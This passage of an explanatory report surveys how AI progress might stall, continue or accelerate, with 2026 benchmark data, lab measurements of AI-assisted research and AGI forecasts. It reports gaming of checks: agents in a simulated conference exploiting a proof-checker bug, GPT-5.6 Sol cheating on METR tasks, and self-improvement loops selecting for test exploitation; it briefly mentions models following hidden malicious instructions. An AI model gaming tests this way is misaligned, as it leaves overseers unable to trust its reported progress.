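| Hardware and algorithms | × 4.5 | 4.6 |
| Hardware only | × 1.5 | 17 |

On these figures, flat spending would slow AI progress but not stall it. A stall would also require algorithms to stop improving. But researchers test new algorithms on large numbers of chips, so a freeze in spending could slow their improvement too. The middle row is therefore probably optimistic.

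More effective compute also doesn't necessarily bring proportionally more capability. If each tenfold increase in compute adds the same amount of capability, exponential growth in compute produces steady progress, but if capability grows in proportion to compute, progress is exponential. Genewein and colleagues think nobody can yet say which is closer to the truth.

If progress at the frontier stalled, a lot would still change because existing abilities would keep getting cheaper. If the cost of a fixed task falls by three-quarters each year, work that needs $1 billion of computing today would cost about $15,000 in eight years. A government planning for a plateau should therefore expect AI to spread widely.

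### Larger models and more data

When developers use more chips, electricity and training data, their models predict the data better. The improvement has followed fairly regular power laws, in which each doubling of the inputs cuts the error by about the same proportion, so the absolute gains shrink. The new abilities that a lower error will bring are harder to predict.

A chess engine plays better when it has more computing power to search through possible moves. But no computer could search all of them, and the big gains came from engines that learned which moves were worth considering. Genewein and colleagues conclude that scaling a single model probably also requires new ideas, even if more computing power would be enough in theory.

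The most immediate obstacle is data. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) expect internet data to grow too slowly after 2028 to support even the current rate of progress. The group includes the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, and staff of OpenAI and Anthropic.

Developers can replace some of this data with AI-generated material. Training a model on its own unfiltered output tends to make it worse. A better method is to have the model attempt a problem many times, check the attempts with a program, and train the next model on the successes. DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess and Go in roughly this way, by playing against itself.

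This works best where checking is quick and reliable, as in mathematics and programming. In biology, the check may be a laboratory experiment that takes weeks and gives a noisy result. A data shortage would therefore more likely make progress uneven than stop it everywhere. AI research is mostly digital, so it is one of the fields where the shortage should matter least.

### New technical paradigms

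The current paradigm is to train a large neural network to predict human-made data and then refine it with further training. Developers are already extending it, for instance by trying to build models that keep learning after release. Genewein and colleagues call such changes "evolutions" and reserve "paradigm shift" for more drastic ones, such as a completely new architecture or chips that work more like neurons.

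This route depends mainly on research effort, including many failed experiments. It could produce a system that learns with much less data or energy. Nobody can forecast when such a breakthrough will come, because anyone who knew what it was would already have made most of it. Scenario writers can only assume that one happens or that it doesn't.

Paradigm shifts matter most for the stalled path, because the current approach may have flaws that scaling cannot fix. Possible examples are models' tendencies to state falsehoods confidently and to follow malicious instructions hidden in a document. Both problems have eased in newer models without a paradigm shift, which is some reason for optimism, although they could keep shrinking for years without ever disappearing.

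Alexander Lerchner, one of the DeepMind researchers, suspects a deeper flaw, the "abstraction barrier". Today's models learn from concepts humans have already formed, so they may be unable to form fundamentally new ones from raw observation. He and his colleagues think it very unlikely that a modern model trained only on science from before Newton could reason its way to general relativity.

This argument rests on an intuition about what such a model could do. AI has since proved new mathematical results, which is some evidence against a strict barrier, but it mostly used concepts that mathematicians had supplied. If the barrier is real, AI would have to form new concepts by testing them against the physical world. Progress would then slow to the speed of laboratory science, though groups of AI systems could still become very capable.

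### Coordination among agents

If individual AI systems stopped improving at about human level while effective compute kept growing, developers could run millions of them. Genewein and colleagues cite an estimate that the number of AI workers could grow about 25-fold a year. This route requires computing capacity and a way to organise the workers, and it produces a group that can solve problems none of its members could solve alone.

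AI groups would have some advantages over human ones. A company can copy a trained agent and everything it has learned far faster than it can train a new employee. An AI manager could talk to every worker directly, which would remove much of the need for middle management. *Artificial symbiotic intelligence* (Bratton, Agüera y Arcas and Manyika, 2026) suggests that AGI may first arrive as a society of agents whose combined abilities exceed those of any one model.

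But many tasks are hard to divide. If a project has ten steps and each depends on the result of the one before, a million agents can't do them at the same time. Human groups also benefit from members who know different things, whereas many AI groups consist of copies of one model with different instructions. Today's AI groups gain mainly from working in parallel. In *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?* (2026), the futurist Ramez Naam is sceptical that large swarms will bring dramatic gains in capability.

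Cheating can also spread through a group of agents. In one experiment, a group of agents had to prove increasingly hard mathematical conjectures for a simulated conference. One agent found a bug in the automated proof checker that let it swap a hard problem for a trivial one, and others copied the trick. Some agents objected, tried to alert the organisers and eventually staged a boycott, but they had no power to stop the cheating. A developer who looked only at the number of accepted proofs would have mistaken the cheating for rapid progress.

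### Recursive self-improvement

AI systems can do research that produces better AI systems, which then do more or better research. Genewein and colleagues distinguish three ways this can happen. AI can improve the code and chip designs behind its successors. It can produce proofs, software and other data that later models learn from. Groups of agents can also specialise and use the resources this saves to expand.

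Developers already use AI in limited ways to write research code and generate training data, but it is unclear what will happen when AI does nearly all the work. Chan and colleagues estimate that if AI reached expert level at today's running costs, one leading developer's current computing capacity could run the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers, compared with the thousands of human researchers that leading companies employ.

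More researchers don't guarantee faster progress, because research tends to get harder as a field uses up its easy discoveries. Keeping up Moore's law now takes about 18 times as many researchers as in the 1970s. Genewein and colleagues point out that a developer with tenfold annual growth in effective compute could run 18 times as many AI researchers after little more than a year. This is a strong reply for the thinking that research requires, but the additional AI researchers would still need chips for their experiments.

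Self-improvement could also fail because nobody can measure it. A system that revises itself needs a quick test of whether each revision helped. Static benchmarks soon stop distinguishing between good systems, and human judges can't easily grade work beyond their own ability. With a poor test, the loop would select for systems that exploit the test's weaknesses, like the agents at the simulated conference.

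### A simple model of the feedback

The statistician I. J. Good wrote about an "intelligence explosion" as early as 1959. The mathematics mostly comes from economics, where in 1995 Charles Jones published a standard model of how research produces new ideas. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), also from Google DeepMind, takes its measure of the returns to research from a 2020 study of research productivity by Nicholas Bloom and colleagues. The DeepMind paper credits Tom Davidson with the term "software-only singularity", which means runaway progress with a fixed stock of chips.

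In its simplest form, the model is

dA/dt = c · R^λ · A^(1−β)

Here A is AI capability, dA/dt is how fast it rises, R is research effort and c is a constant that sets the overall speed. The exponent λ (lambda) determines how much the speed rises when effort increases. If λ is below 1, doubling the effort less than doubles the speed, for instance because researchers duplicate each other's work. The higher the exponent β (beta), the faster ideas get harder to find.

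If human researchers do all the work and their number stays fixed, growth slows. With β = 1, capability rises by the same amount each month, so if the first doubling takes 12 months, the second takes 24 and the third 48.

Suppose AI supplies the effort, so that R rises in proportion to A. Replacing R with A (and absorbing the proportion into c) gives dA/dt = c · A^(1+λ−β). Dividing by A gives the growth rate, c · A^(λ−β). As AI improves, the growth rate rises if λ is larger than β, falls if λ is smaller, and stays constant if they are equal.

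Each doubling of A multiplies the growth rate by 2^(λ−β) and so divides the time needed for the next doubling by the same number. With β = 1 and λ = 1.2, that number is 2^0.2, or about 1.15. If the first doubling takes 12 months, the second takes about 10.4 months. With λ = 0.8, the second takes about 13.8 months.

| | λ = 1.2 | λ = 1 | λ = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First doubling | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months |
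| Second doubling | 10.4 months | 12 months | 13.8 months |
| Sixth doubling | 6 months | 12 months | 24 months |
| Eleventh doubling | 3 months | 12 months | 48 months |
| Time for the first ten doublings | 5.8 years | 10 years | 20.2 years |

The three cases would be hard to tell apart at first. The second doubling differs between them by only a few months, which is less than the usual error in measuring AI progress. By the eleventh doubling, however, one path is 16 times as fast as another. A government that waited for clear evidence of acceleration might have little time left to respond.

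With λ = 1.2, the doubling times shrink so quickly that infinitely many of them would fit into about 7.7 years. Capability can't become infinite, so the equation must stop holding before then, when developers run into some limit that it leaves out. With λ = 0.8, AI keeps improving, but at a falling rate. To get a plateau, a scenario writer has to add another cause, such as a flaw in the current paradigm or a shortage of chips.

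### Estimates of the returns to research

Analysts usually report the ratio λ/β, which they call the returns to research effort, or r. Progress accelerates if r is above 1 and slows if it is below. Analysts don't need to know λ and β separately, because over a period of steady growth r equals the growth rate of the technology divided by the growth rate of research effort, and both rates can be estimated from historical data.

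*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) gives a recent example. AI's efficiency, meaning the work it gets out of a given amount of computation, has been growing about 2.5 times a year. Staff numbers at leading AI companies, a proxy for research effort, have been growing about 2.4 times a year. As logarithmic growth rates, these are 0.92 and 0.86, a ratio of 1.07. Each doubling of cumulative research effort has therefore made AI about 2.1 times as efficient, barely more than the factor of 2 needed to keep progress from slowing.

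Tadepalli compares this result with estimates by Eth and Davidson (2025), Davidson and Houlden (2025), Erdil and colleagues (2024), and Ho and Whitfill (2025).

| Estimate | Based on | Central value of r | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tadepalli | AI efficiency and company staff | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |
| Eth and Davidson | Several areas of software | None given | 1–4 |
| Davidson and Houlden | Computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
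| Erdil and colleagues | Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |

Most of the central values are above 1, but most of the ranges include values above and below 1. Some of the data come from chess and image recognition, which may be poor guides to research on the most advanced models. On this evidence alone, it is reasonable to think acceleration is somewhat more likely than not, but not to be confident of it.

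Chan and colleagues calculate that if r stayed between about 1.2 and 1.9 after AI had taken over all AI research, and nothing else got in the way, progress would become ten times faster within about 18 months. A year's worth of progress at today's pace would then take about five weeks. In the example above with λ = 1.2, the same speed-up would take about seven years. The timing depends heavily on how far λ exceeds β and how fast AI is already improving when it takes over the research. Davidson and Eth also co-wrote the paper, so it isn't an entirely independent check on their estimates.

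Another weakness of the simple model is that it treats quality and quantity as interchangeable. It implies that enough first-year computer science students could do better AI research than a leading scientist. Tadepalli therefore separates efficiency from capability (here, the share of research tasks that AI can do at all) and finds that an explosion needs both to grow fast enough.

Greater efficiency alone is not enough, because the tasks that still need humans limit the pace of research. Suppose every project requires all the tasks, and AI does nine-tenths of them instantly. Even if all the human researchers move to the last tenth, research can go at most ten times faster. Greater capability alone is not enough either, because the same chips have to cover more and more tasks, leaving less AI labor for each.

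Capability looks like the easier condition to meet. Tadepalli uses METR's data on how long a task AI can complete to estimate capability's returns at 3.45, and anything above 1 is enough. This estimate assumes that research tasks resemble METR's mostly software-based ones, and that there are few enough very long tasks for the rest to be automated quickly. Efficiency has the lower returns of the two in 80% of simulations, so it is the likelier bottleneck.

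Both conditions hold in 49% of the simulations. The simulations only combine the ranges found in noisy historical data, so this figure is not the probability of an explosion. They are more useful for showing how much the outcome depends on efficiency growth. An explosion occurs in none of the fifth of simulations with the slowest efficiency growth, and in 85% of the fifth with the fastest. Better measurements of efficiency inside AI companies would therefore narrow the range of plausible scenarios more than any other data in the model.

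### Whether research effort can replace compute

The main objection to these models is that they include the number of researchers but not the chips they need. Suppose a company has enough chips for 100 large experiments a week. Ten times as many researchers could choose better experiments, but they could still run only 100 a week. If progress depends mostly on the number of experiments, the new researchers would add little.

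Economists use the elasticity of substitution, written σ (sigma), to measure how easily one input can replace another. If σ is near zero, labour and chips work only in fixed proportions, like drivers and taxis. If it is well above 1, a company can make up for a lack of chips with more or better thinking.

*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) estimated σ from data on four leading AI companies between 2014 and 2024. In the paper's basic model, labour and compute are strong substitutes, so a shortage of chips would not prevent an intelligence explosion. A second version accounts for the growing size of experiments on the most advanced models. In that version, σ is close to zero, and AI researchers could not speed up progress much without more chips.

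The same data therefore support opposite conclusions, depending on whether researchers have to test ideas at full scale, which Chan and colleagues consider unresolved. Small experiments can mislead because some methods that work on small models fail on large ones. But researchers can already predict some results from very small experiments, and AI might find better ways to do so. The estimates use data from only four companies, which is too little to show which conclusion is right. Whitfill also co-wrote the highest estimate of r in the table, so a researcher can think that the returns to research are high and that chips could still be the bottleneck.

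Tadepalli deliberately leaves this problem out. In that model, compute means only the chips that run AI researchers, not those that train new models or run experiments. The 49% figure would presumably be lower if shortages of chips for training and experiments could also stop an explosion.

Naam (2026), in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, calculates that the loop would have to be roughly five to ten times stronger to sustain itself, let alone run away. This estimate is far more pessimistic than an r of 1.07, though the two figures may not measure the same thing. Naam still expects very fast progress by the standards of other technologies, and concedes that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI. By contrast, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026), in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, expects automated research to produce so much progress in a single year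 that AI soon matches the best experts in every field.

Naam's estimate is a good reason not to treat an explosion as the default. But effective compute grows about tenfold a year, so a gap of five or ten times is less reassuring than it sounds, especially if the strength of the loop grows with compute.

### Money, energy and time

Spending on AI hardware can't keep growing 2.5-fold a year for long. From a hypothetical $100 billion a year, it would reach nearly $10 trillion five years later, around a twelfth of what the world economy now produces in a year. AI would need to earn enough to justify this, and nobody knows whether it will. If investors lost confidence, developers could still use the chips they had, so progress would probably slow rather than stop immediately.

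Money matters less if progress comes mainly from better algorithms, because developers then need fewer new chips for each improvement. An investment crash would therefore do the most damage if building larger models were the only way to make progress.

Energy and materials are harder to increase quickly, even with enough money. New data centres need power, land, water and rare earths, as well as chips from a supply chain that takes years to expand. Some companies want to put data centres in orbit, which would ease the pressure on land and power grids but add risks such as satellite collisions. Chips also sit idle much of the time while data arrives from memory or other chips, so adding more of them can bring diminishing gains as models grow, even with plenty of electricity.

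The time research takes may be the hardest limit to get around. According to Chan and colleagues, a large training run can last three months or more. If every improvement needed a new run of that length, there could be at most four rounds of improvement a year, however many AI researchers there were. In the example with λ = 1.2, the doubling time falls to three months at the eleventh doubling, so the loop might start to slow around that point.

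Developers can avoid some of the wait for training runs by training an existing model further, and more efficient methods can shorten the runs, but how far either approach can go is unclear. Physical experiments are even harder to speed up. AI can design a new chip quickly, but a factory still has to make it, and AI can't make a chemical reaction run or an organism grow faster by thinking faster. Most of the argument about an intelligence explosion therefore concerns software, because each round of improvement would take years if it required manufacturing new chips.

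Governments may also slow AI down on purpose, after a serious accident or a public backlash. Genewein and colleagues think this could make further scaling politically or commercially impossible even where it was technically feasible. But they expect economic and military competition to discourage a slowdown, since governments would fear falling behind if they slowed down alone.

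## What the measurements and forecasts of 2026 say about the pace

On most measures, AI improved faster in 2026 than in the previous two years, probably partly because AI itself contributed to the research. It is much less clear whether the acceleration will last. Forecasts made during the year of when AGI will arrive still differ by decades.

### Benchmarks near their limits

The steepest rise was in mathematics. Earlier in 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro scored 38% on Tier 4 of FrontierMath, according to *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* by Epoch AI, the research group that runs the benchmark. Astra, released in September, scored 97.6%, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*. The scores aren't strictly comparable because Astra was tested on a revised version of the benchmark. OpenAI's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had scored 83.0% on that version, so most of the rise seems to have come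 before Astra.

In May 2026, traders on Manifold's *What will be the best FrontierMath Tier 4 score*, a small online prediction market, gave a 4% chance to a score of 90% or more by the end of the year. They thought a score between 60% and 80% was most likely. A small market is a poor guide to expert opinion, but its forecasts suggest that the speed of progress surprised even people who followed the benchmark.

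OpenAI funded FrontierMath and had access to 28 of the 48 original Tier 4 problems and their solutions, so a high score could partly reflect familiarity with the test. GPT-5.4 Pro solved 55% of the problems that OpenAI had not seen and 25% of the others. The difference was not statistically significant, but it counts against the idea that GPT-5.4 Pro had memorised answers. It doesn't rule out memorisation by Astra.

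Astra's score also leaves almost no room for improvement, so Tier 4 can no longer show whether progress is speeding up or slowing down. Other tests still can, but their results conflict. The table compares Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol using OpenAI's own figures.

| Test | Subject | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | Mathematics | 83.0% | 97.6% |
| AutomationBench | Professional work | 18.1% | 41.4% |
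| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | Command-line work | 37.3% | 57.9% |
| OSWorld 2.0 | Computer use | 65.7% | 72.6% |
| DeepSWE | Software engineering | 72.7% | 74.1% |
| LifeSciBench | Life sciences | 59.9% | 60.3% |
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index | Several subjects combined | 60.9 | 61.2 |

From one model to the next, the AutomationBench score more than doubled, while the combined index barely rose. Both results compare the same two models from one company, so neither is a reliable measure of the pace of AI progress on its own.

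### How long a task AI can finish

METR's measure of task length also has a ceiling in practice, although it should be less vulnerable to this problem because it has no fixed top score. Only five of the 228 tasks in the suite take people 16 hours or longer, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*. METR (2026) had already acknowledged in January that the latest models could do nearly all of the tasks.

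Cheating makes the results even harder to interpret. In June 2026, METR found that GPT-5.6 Sol had cheated on some of the tasks. The model's task length was about 11.3 hours if METR counted the cheating attempts as failures, about 71 hours if it excluded them, and more than 270 hours if it counted them as successes. METR did not consider any of these figures robust.

Compared with the 12 hours METR measured in February, the strictest scoring suggests no progress in four months and the loosest suggests a more than twentyfold increase, so the figures are little help in judging the pace.

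METR also estimates the length of tasks that models can complete 80% of the time, which is shorter than the length they can complete half the time. In April 2026, the best measured model reached about 1.5 hours at the 80% level. On 8 May, METR added a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model, which reached 3 hours and 6 minutes. That was about twice the previous record, but Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, had estimated about 6 hours and called the result a key thing to watch. By that test, the case for a sudden acceleration that spring was weaker than it had looked.

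METR has limited capacity and may measure a model late or skip it, according to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. A gap in its results is therefore not a sign that progress has stalled.

### Whether the trend has bent

A single model can be an outlier, so it helps to look at longer trends. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) fitted several curves to the history of four measures of capability and tested how well each curve predicted data left out of the fit. Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration. Epoch AI attributes this to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering.

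Epoch AI also combines many benchmarks into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). It reports that the best score has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for other models. But the rise since 2024 has been roughly a straight line, which looks like a single increase in speed. If AI were speeding up its own development in a feedback loop, the line should keep getting steeper.

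A jump in scores can also have causes other than AI doing research. Todd points out that Anthropic had been behind on the ECI and may simply have caught up when it released Mythos. The company may also have increased its training compute unusually sharply. Mythos cost about five times as much to use as its predecessor, which suggests that it is about five times larger. A developer can't repeat such an increase every few months, so some of the apparent acceleration would be progress that arrived early.

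Pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict large amounts of text, is where a shortage of data should show up first. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published Anthropic's record of pretraining loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, had published OpenAI's record a month earlier. Loss has fallen at both companies, which is some evidence that pretraining still works. But pretraining loss doesn't measure the effects of reinforcement learning, the later stage that teaches models to solve science problems and write code, so it could miss much of the recent progress.

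### AI's part in the research at OpenAI

The more direct evidence on feedback comes from inside the companies. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published on 6 September, describes how the company's researchers use coding agents. A sequel with the same main title followed on 18 November. The main measure is how often agents complete the tasks researchers give them, with tasks grouped by how long they would probably take a person. For the September report, an AI classifier judged whether the agents had succeeded, and OpenAI left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain.

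Between March and October, the share of tasks that agents completed without human help rose from 23% to 46% for tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) adds that the rate varied widely by kind of work. From August to mid-October, agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs for problems, but only 25% of the time at writing the code that runs finished models for users.

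These figures have a serious weakness, which OpenAI acknowledges. Researchers choose what to delegate, and they may have learned which tasks agents are good at, which would raise the success rate even if the agents stayed the same. The rise from 23% to 46% is therefore evidence that delegation works better than it did, but weaker evidence that the agents themselves improved that much.

A success rate of 46% also doesn't mean that research goes nearly twice as fast, because researchers have to check the agents' results. Suppose a researcher delegates ten three-hour tasks and spends half an hour checking each result (an invented figure). The agents complete about 14 of the 30 hours of work, and checking takes five hours, so the researcher saves about nine hours. Failed attempts may still contain useful work, but they may also contain errors that take more than half an hour to find.

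The researchers value the agents. In October, the median researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day at list prices, and the researcher at the 90th percentile used $23,000 worth. In a survey of 101 people, the median respondent said they would give up 40% of the team's headcount or 30% of its computing capacity to keep the best agents, though the question was hypothetical. Respondents were less willing to lose computing capacity than to lose colleagues, which fits the view that chips could become the main bottleneck.

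Usage figures are weaker evidence of progress. Agents at OpenAI ran for an average of 5.7 eight-hour workdays per researcher per day in October, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). A day that an agent spends on a useless experiment adds as much to this number as a day that leads to a discovery. Researchers also ran more experiments each in August than in any month since January 2025, but by August OpenAI had far more computing capacity.

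The agents seem weakest at deciding what to work on. In September, high-level planning was a minimal part of their output, and over half of their successful four-to-eight-hour tasks in the previous six months had needed at least one human intervention. Researchers interviewed for the November study complained about the agents' judgement and about "AI slop". They said people had come up with the ideas they discussed behind Astra, but that Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, had helped to produce key insights for Astra's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra.

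OpenAI announced in September that it had met its goal of an automated "research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. OpenAI set the first goal and also judged whether it had met it. The company expects overall progress to lag behind its figures for code and experiments, because the tasks that are hardest to automate will take up a growing share of researchers' time.

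### METR's assessment of Anthropic

Anthropic has published a comparable measure. Its AI, Claude, led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. Claude leads a task when it does most of the work from a broad instruction while a person supervises. The figure relies partly on Claude's own ratings of the work, so it is hard to know how much weight to give it. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes letting outside evaluators monitor such numbers.

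METR spent 11 weeks at Anthropic for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), with a team equal to about two and a half full-time people. The team interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data on benchmarks, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

METR estimated that Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did from March 2024 to October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8 (Bot Mutiny, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast*, 2026). The estimate is based on Anthropic's own version of the ECI.

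The confidence interval understates the uncertainty. Other reasonable ways of analysing the benchmarks gave results from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models reduced the estimate to 1.4. METR says this figure may be lower because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would exaggerate its later improvement, or because other companies tune their models more closely to benchmarks.

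METR tentatively guesses that AI assistance causes about 80% of the current acceleration. If the 1.9 figure is accurate, Anthropic would have improved its models only about 1.2 times as fast as before without that help. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the acceleration. This weakens Todd's second explanation, at least for Anthropic after October 2025. METR also thinks other factors mattered more in late 2025.

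Nobody outside Anthropic and METR can check much of this. Anthropic had the right to remove confidential information, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to avoid helping other AI developers. METR's researchers also disagreed among themselves and had no comparison group of Anthropic researchers working without AI.

The estimate also covers only well-specified tasks, which a program or an AI model can grade. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports METR's warning that progress on messier tasks may not have accelerated as much. METR thought AI could not yet make "highly significant and fully autonomous contributions" to the most important parts of training models. But Anthropic's researchers described early signs that it might soon, and METR found no shortage of compute or data holding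 the company back.

Anthropic's August risk report was more cautious, and METR thinks it understated the acceleration. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the catastrophic risks from the models of mid-July were low, but considers it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research. Outsiders who relied on published documents in July therefore probably underestimated how fast AI was improving.

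### The dispute over whether AGI has arrived

OpenAI released Astra on 4 September. In the announcement, it promised "a new generation of intelligence" but did not claim that Astra was AGI. According to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*, Greg Brockman marked the release by noting that the model had saturated ARC-AGI-3, and within hours the press was reporting his position as an announcement that the era of broadly human-level AI had begun.

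The improvement on ARC-AGI-3 was very large, since GPT-5.6 Sol had scored only 7.8%. One of the standard objections to calling AI general no longer applies to a model that learns unfamiliar games about as efficiently as people do.

OpenAI's research study, published two days after the release, is harder to reconcile with Brockman's view. It reports that agents need substantial human steering on complex tasks, and that people set the research priorities and judge the results. OpenAI also has a separate goal of an automated researcher for 2028, which it would have little reason to set if its AI already matched its staff at most cognitive work. The best argument for Brockman's view is that AGI requires only breadth, so a system could qualify even if it were worse than experts at long projects.

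The dispute has little bearing on the pace of progress, since Astra would be no more capable if everyone agreed to call it AGI.

### The forecasts

The largest recent survey, *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), used one of the stricter definitions of AGI. Between 20 April and 11 May, the Forecasting Research Institute asked AI experts, members of the public and superforecasters (people with an unusually good record of prediction) when most of the panel would agree that AGI existed. To qualify, a system had to outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, and cost no more than five times as much as human labour.

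The median expert gave an 80% chance of AGI before 2100. If it does arrive by then, the median year is 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Multiplying by the 80% gives an overall chance of about 20% by 2039 and 40% by 2050, and it probably doesn't reach 50% until the second half of the 2050s. The overall figures are approximate because they combine the medians of separate answers.

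The same experts were too cautious about the near future. They expected the best model's task length at 80% success to reach 3.4 hours by the end of 2026, and Mythos came within 20 minutes of that figure while the survey was still open. They also expected 8 hours by 2030, about two decades before their median date for AGI. Presumably they think long software tasks are a small part of what AGI would have to do, which is reasonable given such a demanding definition.

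Other forecasts are much earlier, as the table shows. The figures for Metaculus, a forecasting website, come from 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines*.

| Forecaster | Date | Event | Central estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts on the institute's panel | April–May 2026 | Most of the panel agrees that AGI exists | 2050, if before 2100 |
| Superforecasters on the same panel | April–May 2026 | The same | 2047, if before 2100 |
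| Metaculus | February 2026 | AI meets four conditions for AGI | 2033 |
| Dwarkesh Patel | November 2026 | AI matches the best experts in every field | By 2030 |
| Ege Erdil | November 2026 | Full automation | 2040 |

Earlier in 2026, Patel would have put superintelligence at least most of a decade away. AI's rapid advance in mathematics was a major reason for the change in forecast. Progress in other work may depend on how closely it resembles mathematics, where results are unusually easy to check. Checking takes effort even in mathematics. OpenAI released a large set of results on 6 October, withdrew three manuscripts the next day because of a sign error, and revised 14 others.

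AI research lies somewhere in between. Researchers can measure quickly whether a change improves a small model, but they need judgement to decide which changes to try at full scale. Patel's argument is therefore stronger for AI research than for most other fields, but it also depends on the claim that automated AI research would soon produce AI that is good at everything else.

In a debate that Patel published on 27 November, Erdil, an AI researcher, gave about a 20% chance of an intelligence explosion that produces AI better than any human expert before 2029. Erdil and colleagues' estimate of low returns to research, based on computer chess, would fit a longer timeline. OpenAI's figures are another reason for caution, because the work its agents do worst could delay all the rest.

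The early and late forecasts partly describe different events, so they conflict less than the dates suggest. The table's forecasts from before the summer also predate Astra and METR's assessment. The institute's panel would probably give different dates today, though an expert who doubts that benchmarks reflect real work could reasonably change their forecast very little.

### The paths since July 2026

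Progress now looks unlikely to stall in the next year or two. Most measures still showed progress in late 2026, and METR found nothing at Anthropic that would soon stop it. Progress could still level off later, for example if investors lost patience or if reinforcement learning stopped bringing large gains. On this evidence, the appliedAI Institute's 5% probability of a plateau by 2029 seems about right, and is certainly not too low.

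Choosing between steady and accelerating progress is harder. METR's findings favour acceleration, because they suggest that AI is already causing much of the extra speed. But a doubling is far less than the tenfold speed-up that Chan and colleagues describe for an intelligence explosion, and one year of data can't show whether the rate will rise again. Progress at a higher but fairly constant speed fits the evidence almost as well. A second assessment in late 2027 would help to distinguish the two, because the rate should be well above 1.9 by then if the feedback is strengthening.

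A deliberate slowdown has become a more serious possibility since July. Kahn (2026) reports in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* that Pachocki called for AI companies to slow down voluntarily and for mandatory safety rules. On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also urged the industry to slow down. Pachocki has since proposed common limits, based on pretraining loss and other measurements, that companies would not cross until they could understand and monitor their models well enough. Anthropic was meanwhile improving its models about twice as fast as before, so these calls had not yet had much visible effect.

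OpenAI's experience shows why a partial slowdown may achieve little. In August, the company restricted work on Astra because of the model's possible hacking abilities. Over the following week, reinforcement learning for Astra-class models used 59% less computing capacity, but work on other models took up about 85% of the freed capacity. A limit on one model or one company could similarly move research elsewhere.

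SDAIA had finished its study by 8 July, before Astra's release, METR's assessment and the companies' calls for a slowdown. A reader in December 2026 should probably give less weight to any of its scenarios that assume an early stall, and more to any in which AI speeds up its own development or governments and companies try to restrain it.

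## The Saudi call for partnership and the gaps it is meant to close

Abdullah Alswaha, the Saudi minister of communications and information technology, made the call in a speech to the Global Dialogue in Geneva. He argued that a few countries hold most of the advanced AI capabilities, data centres and frontier models, so the international community shares a responsibility not to leave the rest of the world behind. Okaz reported that SDAIA's president, Abdullah Alghamdi, attended, along with government leaders, companies, academics and civil society groups.

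In his speech, Alswaha explained the problem more clearly than the remedy. According to MCIT, he said Saudi Arabia was working to connect East with West and North with South through its location, digital infrastructure and energy. He promised language models that would serve "a broad segment of the world's population". He also said the kingdom's role in founding the Digital Cooperation Organization (DCO), an international body for the digital economy, was helping more than a billion people get access to advanced AI. The ministry doesn't explain who these people are or what counts as access.

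Neither account mentions a sum of money, a deadline or the countries that would receive help. The South Centre, an intergovernmental organisation of developing countries, was more demanding at the same meeting. In its *SC Statement to 1st Global Dialogue on AI Governance, July 2026* (2026), it asked governments to carry out their existing commitments, with financing and measurable progress.

Alswaha's boldest proposal was to treat access to AI as a human right. Such a right would need a definition of access, because a free chatbot is cheap to provide, but the companies that own the most capable models can withhold them. Human rights usually protect people from their own governments, so a right to AI might stop a state from blocking or censoring a model. MCIT's account covers only inequality between countries.

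He had made a similar appeal about a year earlier, warning of an "existential gap" in access to AI. Arab News' *Saudi communications minister urges decisive action, global cooperation to address AI divide* reports that he said countries were falling behind in computing infrastructure, data and algorithms. According to MCIT's *Communications Minister Holds Bilateral Meetings in Geneva to Strengthen Partnerships* (2026), he met ministers from Qatar, Pakistan, Costa Rica and Barbados separately from his Geneva speech to discuss technical training, digital infrastructure and possible partnerships.

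### From Geneva to Riyadh

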